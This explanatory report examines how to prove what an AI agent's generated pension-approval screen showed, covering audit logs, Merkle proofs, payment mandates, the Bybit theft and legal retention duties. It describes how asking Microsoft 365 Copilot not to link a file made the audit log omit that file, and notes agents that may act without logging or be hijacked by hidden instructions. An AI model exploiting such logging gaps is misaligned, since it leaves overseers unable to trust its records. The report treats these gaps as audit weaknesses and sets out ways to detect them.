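```

H1 is the hash of entry 1, H12 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined together, and the root is the hash of H12 and H34. Suppose an outsider received the root in 2026. To prove that entry 1 was in the log, the provider hands over entry 1, H2 and H34. The saver's expert then does the following:

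1. She hashes entry 1 to get H1.
2. She joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H12.
3. She joins H12 to H34, hashes the result, and compares it with the outsider's root.

If the provider has changed "below" to "above", the last step gives a different root. The two extra hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. The proof for one of the provider's two million panels has 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB.

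A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the provider has only added entries to a log. Suppose the provider adds entries 5 and 6, whose joint hash is H56. The new root is the hash of the old root and H56, so anyone who has both roots needs only H56 to confirm that the first four entries are still there unchanged.

A Merkle tree held only by the provider protects records no better than a hash chain does, since the provider can rebuild it. It becomes useful once someone outside the provider has the root hash.

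### Timestamps and public logs

One possible outsider is a time-stamping authority, a service that certifies when it received a hash. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for such services, the provider sends the hash 58, and the authority signs a token that contains the hash and the time. A token dated 10:32 on December 1, 2026 proves that the four entries existed in that form by then. The provider can't get a token with that date for a chain it makes up in 2028.

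The timestamping authority sees only the hash, so it can't confirm that the saver clicked at 10:14:09, or clicked at all. The provider could also have obtained timestamp tokens for two chains that morning, one showing the charge above the button and one showing it below, and later produced whichever helped its case. If the provider gets a token every minute, it could drop entry 4 and hand over the token from 10:15, which covers only the first three entries.

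A public append-only log closes both gaps. Certificate Transparency, the best-known example, covers the certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Companies that issue certificates enter them in public logs built as Merkle trees, so a bank can search for certificates in its name that it never ordered. Anyone with an old root can ask for a consistency proof, and people who compare roots will notice if the log's operator has shown them different histories.

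If the pension provider had to enter one root an hour in a log like this under its own name, everyone could see a second root for the same hour or a later root that covers entry 4. The provider could still change entries before publishing the root. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed root.

Other designs put the root on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained jointly by many parties. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats blockchains, timestamps and transparency logs as alternatives that require trust in different parties. It adds that an append-only log held by the operator still requires everyone to trust the operator. The same applies to the write-once storage that some financial rules call for, because it prevents later edits but can't show what the operator never stored.

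The table lists six things the provider could do and whether a check in 2028 would reveal them.

| What the provider does | Hash chain it keeps itself | Timestamp on the last hash | Root in a public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 1 only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edits entry 1 and recomputes every hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drops entry 4 | No | Only if it has no earlier token to show | Yes |
| Prepares two versions on the same day | No | No | Yes |
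| Never stores the phone's error report | No | No | No |
| Writes "above" in entry 1 from the start | No | No | No |

### Entries that nobody wrote

No tool in the table can detect the missing error report, because there was never anything to hash. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that the problem is general. Suppose the provider claims that every saver's phone displayed the exit charge, but one phone may have failed without the provider recording it. The provider's log would be identical either way, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both cases. "True" would be wrong if a phone failed, and "false" would be wrong if none did, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hash chains don't help, since they would also be identical.

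Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One genuine error report from one phone refutes the provider's claim, even if a thousand other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any failure, from a source the provider doesn't control.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's signed and hash-chained log passes every check and lists three emails to outsiders. The firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Only the gateway's record reveals the discrepancy, though it can't show which of these happened.

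Zhao also cites an experiment on agent software that keeps a log of its own activity. The researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28.

*Accountability of Things* (2023), a paper on smart devices, distributes the second record among many people. Every client that uses a device requests a receipt for the log entry and sends it to auditors. The scheme needs at least one honest auditor who sees every receipt. In the pension case, the saver's phone could act as the client, but the provider wrote the app it would use.

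Certificate Transparency avoids this weakness because a browser can reject a certificate that lacks a log operator's signed promise to include it in the log, and the company that makes the browser is not the one that issues the certificate. The pension app, by contrast, will display an unlogged panel unless the provider programs it not to.

Requiring the provider to publish a root within minutes makes it harder to omit events selectively, because it must decide what to leave out on the morning of December 1, before it knows which savers will sue. It can still leave out a whole class of events, such as all error reports, and may do so without bad intent. An auditor should therefore ask which events the software was set up to record, as well as whether the recorded ones pass their checks.

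### The gap in Microsoft's Copilot log

A gap of this kind affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When Copilot reads a file to answer a question, the customer's audit log is supposed to list that file. Companies rely on this list to find out, for example, whether an employee collected confidential documents before leaving for a competitor.

On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot's audit log sometimes omitted a file that Copilot had summarised. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could cause this at will by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. He came across the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, not while looking for a weakness, so other people could have caused it by accident.

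Microsoft rated the problem "important" and told Korman a full fix would arrive on August 17. It declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw, saying at first that customers didn't have to do anything to get the fix. When Korman pointed out that this contradicted its own published policy, Microsoft replied that only flaws rated "critical" qualified. On August 14 it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

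heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had described the problem at a security conference in August 2024. Logs may therefore have been incomplete for at least a year. The article's headline calls the logs "falsified", but the reported fault was omission: the log still had an entry for the chat, without the name of the file. A hash chain would have passed every check, since nobody had altered anything.

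Microsoft's fix for the Copilot logging problem appears to work. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the author asked Copilot to find a recent document about the problem and summarise it without linking to it. The log listed the files that Copilot had read.

Even a complete audit log of this kind would not show what the user read. The common fields listed in Microsoft's documentation include the files, the time, the app and an identifier for each message, but not the text of the answer. Office 365 for IT Pros found the full answers in separate compliance records in the user's mailbox. An investigator has to know about both sets of records, and even the full text doesn't show how the app laid out the answer.

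Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a similar gap. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found in August 2025 that four kinds of administrative change left no entry in the log, including switching off the record of an agent's conversations. Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but in November two of them were again missing from the log some or all of the time. In March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the fault.

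Korman and Knowles both found the gaps by doing something that should leave an entry and then looking for that entry. An auditor could test the pension provider in the same way by having testers pose as savers, ask for panels and film their screens. If the provider's software loses 1% of panels at random, 300 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one lost panel. The testers would have to use the same range of phones as real savers, because an error that occurs only on small screens won't show up on a laptop.

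### From the log to the pixels

Suppose the provider's log passes every test. Its entries are complete, and its root has been in a public log since the morning of the click. The hash of entry 1 still covers the description the server sent, but not what the saver's phone displayed.

In Shaw's tests, the log of decisions was complete, but it included 287 decisions for which the client never received an answer. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit at which the client would normally have stopped waiting. Shaw therefore warns auditors not to read "recorded" as "carried out". Similarly, a log entry showing that the server sent a panel doesn't prove that the phone displayed it.

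Hashing an image made on the phone would bring the record closer to what the user saw. Once an outsider had the hash, nobody could change the image unnoticed. But the provider wrote the app that makes the image, and the app could capture a different panel from the one on display, through a bug or on purpose.

Remote attestation reduces this doubt. A protected part of a device, or a service that checks the device, signs a statement of which software was running and how it was configured. If the attestation identifies the December 2026 version of the app, an independent expert can examine that version's code and test whether its captures match the screen. The judge would then have to trust the expert and the makers of the phone, but not the provider's account of how the app worked.

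### What the current proposals would record

Individuals have submitted several draft proposals on audit records for agents to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Shaw notes that the effort doesn't yet have a formal working group. Shaw also quotes a concession in one of the drafts that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

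*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording what an agent does, such as calling a tool, making a decision or handing a decision to a person. Each record contains the hash of the previous one, and timestamps under RFC 3161 are optional. To protect privacy, version 01 of the draft, from August, bars the agent's raw inputs and outputs from the log and keeps only their hashes. The operator may store the originals elsewhere, but if it doesn't, the hash of the pension panel's description is useful only to someone who already has a copy.

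Version 01 has no field for the screen the user saw. The closest field is an optional hash of the "context" a person received when the agent handed over a decision. The hash would show which data the agent supplied, but not whether the exit charge was visible on the screen.

The draft's safeguards are stronger against a misbehaving agent than against a dishonest operator. It recommends that a component separate from the agent write the records, reasoning that this component has no incentive to leave anything out. That is reasonable if the agent is the suspect, but in the pension case the provider would also run the separate component, and the provider does have an incentive to leave things out. An appendix comes closer to what the saver needs. It recommends that someone other than the agent's operator, such as an outside auditor, control an unchangeable copy of the records.

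Two of the draft's rules for ordinary mishaps could also help a dishonest operator. A session should end with a closing record that gives the number of entries, which would expose a missing one. But if the agent crashes, monitoring software should add a substitute closing record, so an operator could cut off the end of a session and blame a crash. When someone exercises a legal right to have personal data erased, an operator may also replace a record with a marker, and software that checks the chain accepts the break. An operator could misuse this rule to remove other records, but the marker is visible, so the other side can ask who requested the deletion. According to Shaw, version 11, from November, adds signed statements of completeness. These would still rely on the signer's honesty, but a false signed statement is harder to explain away as an oversight than a missing entry.

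Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that each party keep its own records. The user's side records prompts, approvals and the model's responses; the agent records its actions; and outside services record what they carried out. A shared identifier links the three sets of records. The model's response could include the description of the pension panel, but the draft has no record type for how an app displayed that description. The draft's first version expired on November 19.

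Spreading the records over three parties protects them well when the parties are separate. A panel that one company's agent produces and another company's assistant displays would leave records with both. But Kuehlewind and Birkholz state that their design doesn't protect against collusion among all the roles, or against a service that refuses to record what happened. The pension provider runs the agent, the app and the system that moves the money, so it would write all three sets of records.

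Their design relies on another IETF project, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), for the outside witness. A company sends a signed statement to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The company then can't deny that the statement existed with that content. Because conversations are often confidential, Kuehlewind and Birkholz want later specifications to allow the statement to contain only a hash. The receipt would prove that the provider had registered a particular description of the panel, but not that the description was true.

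Content credentials are signed notes attached to images, videos and other files, using a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They can identify the tool that made a file and the edits to it, and a hash ties the note to the content. For an image of the panel, they could show that the pension app made it and that nobody changed it afterwards. But they don't record whether the app displayed the image to the user, and many programs drop them when saving a new copy.

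| Proposal | What it records | Closest thing to the screen the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Audit Trail*, version 01 | Each action of the agent, with hashes of inputs and outputs | Hash of the context given to a person who takes over a decision |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Prompts, responses, approvals, actions and permissions | The model's response |
| SCITT | Any signed statement | Whatever the signer puts in the statement |
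| C2PA content credentials | Origin and edits of a file | An image of the screen, if someone made one |

Under Sharif's format, software is supposed to preserve fields it doesn't recognise, so the pension provider could add the window size, the scroll position and a list of the components the phone had drawn without waiting for a standard field. A hash chain and a published root would then protect those details along with the rest of the record. But without a common definition, one provider might count the exit charge as "displayed" when the phone received it, and another only when it came into view. A regulator would have to find out which definition each provider used before comparing their records.

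## Approval records and copies the user holds

The saver's approval can itself produce evidence. If her phone had signed the panel's contents when she pressed the approve button, using a key the provider didn't have, the provider could not later have moved the exit charge in its record of the panel without invalidating her signature. She could also have kept her own copy of the panel. Either would have left her less dependent on the provider's files.

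### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature covers a string of data, but the signer sees a picture that software has made from the data. "What you see is what you sign" is the principle that a signature should cover the content as displayed, not only the underlying data. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, with introducing the phrase in 1998. The principle assumes a display the signer can trust, a format that always looks the same, and a signer who pays attention.

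*Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, calls "what you see is what you sign" an "intrinsically wrong" phrase, because nobody sees the bits of an electronic document, only one of their possible representations. This is right in theory, but a court can accept several representations if they all show the exit charge equally clearly.

The hardest premise to meet is that the user can trust the display. A smart card has no screen and signs whatever the attached computer sends it, so a tampered computer can display a $10 payment and have the card sign one for $10,000. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang (1999), in *Providing authentication to messages signed with a smart card in hostile environments*, addressed this by adding a separate verification server and single-use secret codes. They were concerned with a computer the user can't trust. The pension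 saver's phone may be sound, but the provider wrote the app that displays the panel and would ask for her signature.

Even when the display is accurate, a document's format can let its appearance change after signing. A document may contain a field that always shows today's date, so it looks different each day while its signature stays valid. XML, a text format for structured data, often has no fixed appearance until a style sheet gives it one. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* therefore proposes a trustworthy viewer for XML documents, along with signed style sheets. An A2UI panel has the same weakness. A signature on its description would stay valid whether the phone drew the exit charge in black or in pale grey, so the signature would also have to cover everything else that determines how the panel looks.

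No signature can prove that the saver noticed the charge, since even a perfect one proves only that it was on the screen when the saver approved.

### Signing the amount and the payee

Since September 2019, Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required European banks to apply a narrow version of the principle, which the industry calls dynamic linking. When a customer pays online, the bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment must be specific to both, and any change to either must make it invalid. If malware replaces a plumber's account number with a thief's after the customer has approved a €500 payment, the code no longer works.

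The bank must also protect the integrity of the information it displays. But the code depends only on the amount and the payee. Suppose the pension transfer fell under the same rule and the provider showed "$50,000 to Fund B". The code would be valid whether the exit charge appeared above the button, below it or not at all. If the provider had been required to show the $48,000 that would arrive, the saver might at least have asked about the missing $2,000.

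### Signing the words on the screen

Android Protected Confirmation, which Google introduced in 2018, comes closer to signing what the user sees. It works in four steps:

1. The app passes the phone a short plain text, such as "Move $50,000 to Fund B. Exit charge: $2,000."
2. A protected part of the phone, separate from the Android system, takes over the screen and displays the text.
3. The user confirms by pressing a physical button.
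4. A key in the phone's secure hardware signs the text, and the app sends the signed text to the server.

Malware in Android can't make the signed text differ from the text on the screen. The phone also rejects text that is too long to fit, so the charge can't end up below the visible area. If the provider had used this feature, the signed text would be strong evidence of whether the saver's phone displayed the charge before she approved. The saver could use it to show that the charge was left out, but only if she could get a copy.

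The signature also covers extra data that the app supplies and the phone does not display. Developers normally use this for a one-time number that prevents reuse of an old approval, but an app could put contract terms there, which the user would then sign without seeing. The signature does not cover the generated panel shown before the confirmation. Phone makers can choose whether to support the feature, so an app needs another method for users whose phones lack it.

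### Payment mandates for agents

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases made through AI agents. Its central records are mandates, which are signed statements of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two kinds, a Checkout Mandate covering what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate covering how she pays.

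When the user is present, the merchant first signs the final checkout, with its items and prices. The agent then passes the proposed mandates to a Trusted Surface, a screen that all parties trust to obtain the user's consent. This screen may be part of the agent's app, a separate wallet or a browser. AP2 requires it to run on ordinary code, not a language model. It displays the mandates' contents, checks the user's identity, for instance by fingerprint, and signs the mandates.

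The signed Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate repeats the hash and adds the payee, amount and payment instrument, according to AP2's *Payment Mandate*. The shared hash prevents anyone from attaching the approval of one purchase to the payment for another. In a dispute, someone recomputes the hashes and checks both mandates against the receipts. According to AP2, the mandates can then serve as evidence "as to what the user, and each role saw".

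That claim goes too far, because the signature covers only the data that the Trusted Surface was supposed to display, with no fields for an image, an item's position or the window's size. If a pension transfer used AP2 and the checkout listed the exit charge as an item, the saver's signature would cover the charge. A judge would still need evidence of how the Trusted Surface displayed the data to establish what was on her screen. That evidence is easier to get than it would be for a generated panel, because the Trusted Surface runs on ordinary code.

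In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent asks a wallet to approve the purchase of a rabbit for $150. The request contains the mandates and, separately, the text for the confirmation screen, including a small table with the rabbit's breed and price. A wallet that displayed the text without comparing it with the mandates could show $150 while the user approved something else. The agent supplies both, and AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, so every agent is a potential attacker. The wallet can also sign a hash of the text, which would help a court if somebody had kept the text itself.

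AP2 also lets the user approve limits in advance, for instance one pair of shoes from either of two shops. The agent later chooses the shoes and signs the final mandates with its own key. The user's signature covers only her limits, because she never saw the final checkout. If a saver told her agent to find a cheaper fund, her signature would not cover an exit charge unless her limits mentioned one.

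Who signs a mandate matters as much as what it contains. In one version of AP2, the user's wallet signs with a credential issued to her by an outside party, such as a bank. In another, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after she consents on that company's screen. AP2 also allows one company to play every role. If the pension provider did so, the "user's" mandate would be the provider's signed statement that she had agreed. The mandate would be hard to alter once others held copies, but it would not be independent evidence that she had agreed.

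Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, describes a system the company developed with Google that builds evidence in layers. The card issuer or another credential provider first certifies a key on the user's device. The user then signs either the final checkout and payment or a set of limits for the agent with that key. If the user signs limits, the agent signs the final purchase in a third layer. Payment software can enforce a limit on the price or the merchant, but a product's colour or size is only descriptive information.

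In Mastercard's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises confirmation that a consumer was present and approved the shopping cart. This confirmation can be provided without recording how the cart looked. In *Verifiable Intent*, an extension proposed from outside the company, Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026) note that the existing limits describe only the transaction: what, by whom, for how much and with which credential. They want to add outside conditions, such as whether a trading venue is open. A condition about what the screen shows would also need an extension.

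| Method | What the user's approval covers | Does it cover the screen? |
|---|---|---|
| EU dynamic linking | Amount and payee | No, though the bank must protect what it displays |
| Android Protected Confirmation | A short text and undisplayed extra data | The words, but no earlier screen |
| AP2, user present | The merchant's checkout, payee, amount and payment instrument | No, only data that a trusted screen should display |
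| AP2, user absent | Limits on the purchase | No, and the user never sees the final checkout |
| Verifiable Intent | The final purchase, or limits on it | No |

Google and Mastercard have since given both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, for standardisation. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls mandates "a durable record of consent that goes beyond ephemeral UI interactions". They outlast the screen only if somebody keeps them, and AP2 leaves retention and dispute handling to others. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for payment cards, was developing a way for the parties to a card payment to find out what a consumer had authorised.

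### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost over $1.4 billion on February 21, 2025, after its employees approved a transaction with genuine signatures. Several employees had to sign before money could leave the wallet. They checked transactions in the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, another company's product, and signed with keys on separate hardware devices. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the interface showed what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination. But the data they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

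Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, summarises an investigation by Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired. From the signatures alone, it would appear that Bybit's employees had knowingly handed over the money. To show otherwise, investigators had to establish what the interface had served the employees when they signed. Somebody had changed the interface two days before the signing and changed it back before the investigators examined it.

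Sygnia found the altered script in the Chrome caches of three signers' computers. A browser cache stores downloaded files to avoid fetching them again, so the signers had unintentionally kept copies of the evidence. Public web archives, including the Wayback Machine, had also saved the script twice on February 19, first in its original form and later with the malicious code. According to the investigators' times quoted in The Daily Hodl (2025), the altered file appeared at 15:29:25 UTC that day, and Bybit's transaction followed at 14:13:35 on February 21. Two minutes after the transaction, clean files replaced the altered ones on Safe's server.

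An investigator who started with Safe's server that afternoon would have found the correct code. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Safe, which was running its own investigation with Google's Mandiant, found that the attackers had taken steps to erase their traces. The copies outside Safe's control were therefore decisive. They were unusually easy to interpret, because investigators only needed to know what one script contained, and the archive's later copy matched those from the signers' computers.

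The script acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address. If an auditor had tested the interface with her own wallet on February 20, she would have seen nothing wrong. Testers who pose as pension savers face the same limit, since they can only establish what the agent shows to testers.

Sygnia inferred what the signers saw from cached code, which showed what the interface would have displayed. None of these accounts includes a photograph of a signer's monitor. The inference is strong because fixed code produces the same false display every time. It is also supported by a statement from the wallet's team, even though the finding embarrassed them. In the statement, published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the team said that a compromised developer machine had led to "a disguised malicious transaction".

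The theft also tests the premises behind "what you see is what you sign". The signers' hardware devices gave them a second display that the altered web page could not change. But an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says that the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device. Carelessness may not be the only reason. Such devices often show a complex transaction as technical data that few people can interpret, and a trusted display is of little use if the user can understand only the untrusted web page.

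A pension saver would probably find less in her browser cache than Sygnia found in the one it examined. Browsers usually store scripts and images, but not a stream of messages like the one that carries an A2UI panel. An examiner might recover the code that drew the panel but not the description or exit charge it displayed. The Wayback Machine would have no copy of the panel, because it was behind a login.

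### A copy the customer can keep

Long before AI agents, legislators and courts dealt with disappearing web pages by requiring sellers to give customers a copy. EU consumer law requires sellers to provide certain information on a "durable medium", such as paper or an email, that the customer can store and reproduce unchanged.

In Content Services (C-49/11, 2012), customers ticked a box to accept the terms when they signed up for software downloads on a company's website. They then received an email with a link to a page about their right to cancel. The EU's Court of Justice held that customers hadn't received this information, as the law required, because they had to click the link to find it. The page also wasn't a durable medium, because nothing prevented the company from changing it.

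BAWAG (C-375/15, 2017) concerned a bank that sent notices of changed terms to a mailbox inside its online banking site. The Court accepted that such a mailbox could be a durable medium if the customer could store and reproduce the messages for long enough and the bank couldn't alter them on its own. The bank also had to alert the customer to new messages, for instance by emailing an address she normally used. Without such an alert, the bank had only made the information available, which did not count as providing it.

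A pension panel that disappears when the saver closes it would fail this test, as would a chat history that the provider can edit. A PDF sent to her email address would pass, because by 2028 she and the provider would each have a copy, and the provider could not change the information about the charge in her copy.

But a durable copy often reaches the customer only after she has agreed, in which case it does not prove what the panel showed before she clicked. If the PDF gave the charge as $2,000 and the saver did not complain for two years, a judge might doubt her story, but the PDF would still not show where the charge had appeared on the panel. The rules also cover only listed information, such as prices and cancellation rights, so a provider can satisfy them with a standard document that looks nothing like the panel.

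The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 gives electronic records and signatures the same legal standing as paper ones. But if another law requires a contract or record to be in writing, an electronic version may lose its legal effect unless everyone entitled to keep it can retain it and accurately reproduce it later. If the law requires a company to give a consumer information in writing, the consumer must also consent to electronic delivery in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open the files.

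If a law required a written record of a charge, a panel that the user couldn't save might therefore fail as the only such record. The Act requires nothing for most other screens, since it doesn't create a general right to a copy of whatever a company displays. It also requires only that the user could have kept the record, so a "save" button might satisfy it even if most users never saved a copy.

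### Screenshots

A customer who saves a copy of the screen doesn't have to wait for the company's copy. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that a passenger could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued, but Air Canada did not grant it after travel. Moffatt took a screenshot of the answer, bought full-price tickets, and later sent the image to the airline with a refund request.

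Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online, that Moffatt could have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

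The screenshot was good evidence because the dispute was about words and the airline accepted the wording. It also preserved the link that Air Canada relied on, so both sides could argue from the same image. A screenshot of the pension panel would prove less. If the exit charge didn't appear in it, the panel might have lacked the charge, the figure might not have loaded yet, or the saver might not have scrolled down. A screen recording from the moment the panel opened until she clicked would show which had happened, but few people record their screens when they use a pension app.

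### Proof from an outside witness

A user who wants better evidence than a picture could save the data her browser receives, but this wouldn't prove to others that the server sent it. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, gives the browser and the server the same secret keys for each session. These keys assure the browser that a message came from the server, but the user could also have used them to write the message herself.

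TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, closes this gap by adding a second party, the verifier, to the session, without needing the website's cooperation. The user and the verifier each hold part of the user's side of the keys, so neither alone can forge a message from the server. Her browser commits to the encrypted reply before she gets the means to forge it, so she can't change it afterward. The verifier can then sign a statement that the data came from that server. She can black out private parts, such as her account number, before she shows the rest to anyone.

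For the pension panel, TLSNotary could prove that the provider's server had sent a description listing the comparison, the approve button and the exit charge in that order. It would not prove what the saver saw, because it doesn't observe the screen. She would have had to start TLSNotary before asking her question, which is easier in a browser than in the provider's own app. The provider could also object that she and the verifier had colluded, so she would do best to choose a verifier with no interest in the case.

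Research on display witnesses tries to verify what the user's screen showed. *vWitness* (2020) describes a program that watches the display from outside the browser. The program uses computer vision to compare the screen with the web server's specification of how the page should look, and it tolerates harmless differences such as slightly different fonts. It also checks that the request sent to the server matches what the user typed and clicked, and then certifies the result. A program like this should have detected the false transfer screen at Bybit, unless the attackers had also been able to change the specification.

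The design protects an honest server from a tampered computer, but the pension saver needs protection from the server's owner. The provider would write the specification, so if it placed a charge badly, the witness would still certify the panel as correct. The certificate would still help her, because it would establish where the charge appeared at the time of the click. But a generated panel has no specification in advance, so the provider would have to issue one for each panel, and someone would have to keep it.

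### If users can forge their copies

Operators can reasonably object that customers lie too, and forging a screenshot doesn't require AI. Anyone can open a browser's developer tools, delete the line that states an exit charge, and take a screenshot of the altered page. The image has no visible flaws because the browser itself rendered the altered page. A court that accepted every screenshot at face value would invite fraud.

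The objection that a user could forge a picture of the screen applies just as much to the operator, which can edit its own files. It also weakens when both sides have records. For example, a saver's forged picture of a panel in a pension app would have to match the provider's log on the time, the wording, the saver's balance and the version of the app. If the log shows that the server sent a charge and the phone reported displaying it, the saver would have to explain why the picture omits it. The objection is most damaging when the provider has kept no records and asks the judge to reject the only surviving picture.

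When she clicks, the provider's server could also sign a file containing the panel's description, the values, the scroll position and an image from her phone, and email it to her. She couldn't forge the file, or change it without invalidating the signature, and the provider couldn't change the copy in her inbox or plausibly deny having signed it. The cost per transaction would be negligible, and an outside timestamp would establish the date.

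A signed copy can be wrong when it is issued, because the provider decides what goes into it. But the user receives it while she still remembers the approval panel, so she can complain that day. If the provider later changed its log to move the charge for every user, the log would contradict the copies in thousands of inboxes.

A genuine copy may still omit part of what the user saw. The user could have taken one screenshot when the approval panel opened and another after scrolling down to the charge, then shown the court only the first. The judge should therefore ask to see the phone's other pictures from that morning and any scroll record the provider kept.

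## Legal duties to keep, preserve and produce

Most records that would help the saver exist only if the provider chose to make them. The law sometimes removes that choice through three duties that begin at different times.

| Duty | When it begins | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Retention duty | When the firm makes or receives a record, even if nobody ever complains | The classes of record that a law lists, for a set time |
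| Legal hold | When the firm should reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation | Whatever is relevant to that dispute and still exists |
| Duty to produce | When the other side asks for evidence in discovery | Relevant material that the firm has or controls, within a reasonable cost |

Legislators and regulators set retention duties in advance for a whole industry, while a legal hold depends on the facts of one dispute. The hold and the duty to produce are strongest in American law. In most of continental Europe, a party has much less power to demand the other side's files.

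### Meeting one duty and breaching another

Suppose a law requires the pension provider to keep its agent's logs for six months, and the provider's software deletes each log on the day that period ends. The saver approves the transfer on December 1, 2026. In March 2027 her lawyer writes that she intends to sue. Nobody switches off the deletion, so the software deletes her log on June 1. The provider has breached its legal hold, even though it kept the log for as long as the retention law required.

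If the law required a provider to keep its logs for three years and it deleted them after one, it would be breaking the law even if every saver were content. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $125 million because staff had discussed business in messages on their own phones and the firm had not kept them. The SEC did not have to show that any customer had lost money.

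A provider can also keep all its records and still fail in discovery if it produces them in a form the other side can't use. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to translate its data into a reasonably usable form if necessary. If the provider hands over the panel's description with a path where the exit charge should be, and without the components that drew the panel, the saver's lawyer can fairly object that she can't use the description. A judge might then order the provider to display the panel in the 2026 version of the app. But the cost has to be proportionate. A judge may well refuse to order an expensive reconstruction over $2,000, but a class action for 10,000 savers would put $20 million at stake, which could justify the expense.

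The duty to produce covers files that a firm controls but doesn't hold, which generally includes logs it has a legal right to get from a supplier. Firms may have more records than they think. The lawyers Ramsden and Loring (2026) observe in *Ephemerality and Managing Records in the Age of AI* that much of what AI tools create is designed to disappear, or survives somewhere the organisation did not expect.

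The saver is worst off if the provider breaches no duty. If no law requires the provider to keep a record of her panel, it may delete its log after 60 days. She complains two years later, so the hold begins after the log is gone, and the provider can truthfully respond to her discovery request that it has no record.

### Whether a hold can make a firm start recording

A generated panel exists for a few moments in the memory of a server and a phone. A federal court in California dealt with similarly short-lived data in Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell (2007), in which film studios sued TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films. The site's server briefly held visitors' internet addresses and requests in working memory, but its operators had left logging switched off. The court held that data in working memory counted as stored information and ordered the site to start keeping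 it. The court did not punish the operators for losing the earlier data, because they had believed in good faith that they didn't have to keep it.

On this reasoning, a judge could order the pension provider to start storing its panels while a case is under way. That would help savers complaining about a current practice, but it would not recover a panel from 2026.

Legal holds can be very large. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The judge later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million stored conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A hold covers only material that a company stores, and OpenAI said this one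 did not affect business customers whose prompts and outputs it had agreed not to store.

### Whether retention rules reach the screen

Only a retention duty applies before anyone complains, so it matters most when a dispute surfaces late. The useful test for each rule is whether a firm could fully comply and still be unable to show what the customer's screen displayed.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires American brokers to keep copies of the communications they send about their business for at least three years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, treats a chatbot's messages to customers as communications by the firm. If the pension provider were a broker, its panel would most likely count as a communication by the firm too.

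The rule predates generated screens and leaves open what counts as a copy of one. The description the server sent is literally a copy of the message. Brokers must also be able to supply records in human-readable form, so a description that only points to the exit charge would not be enough without the figure. But a plain printout listing the comparison, the approve button and "Exit charge: 4%" would probably satisfy the rule, and the SEC could not tell from it whether the saver had to scroll.

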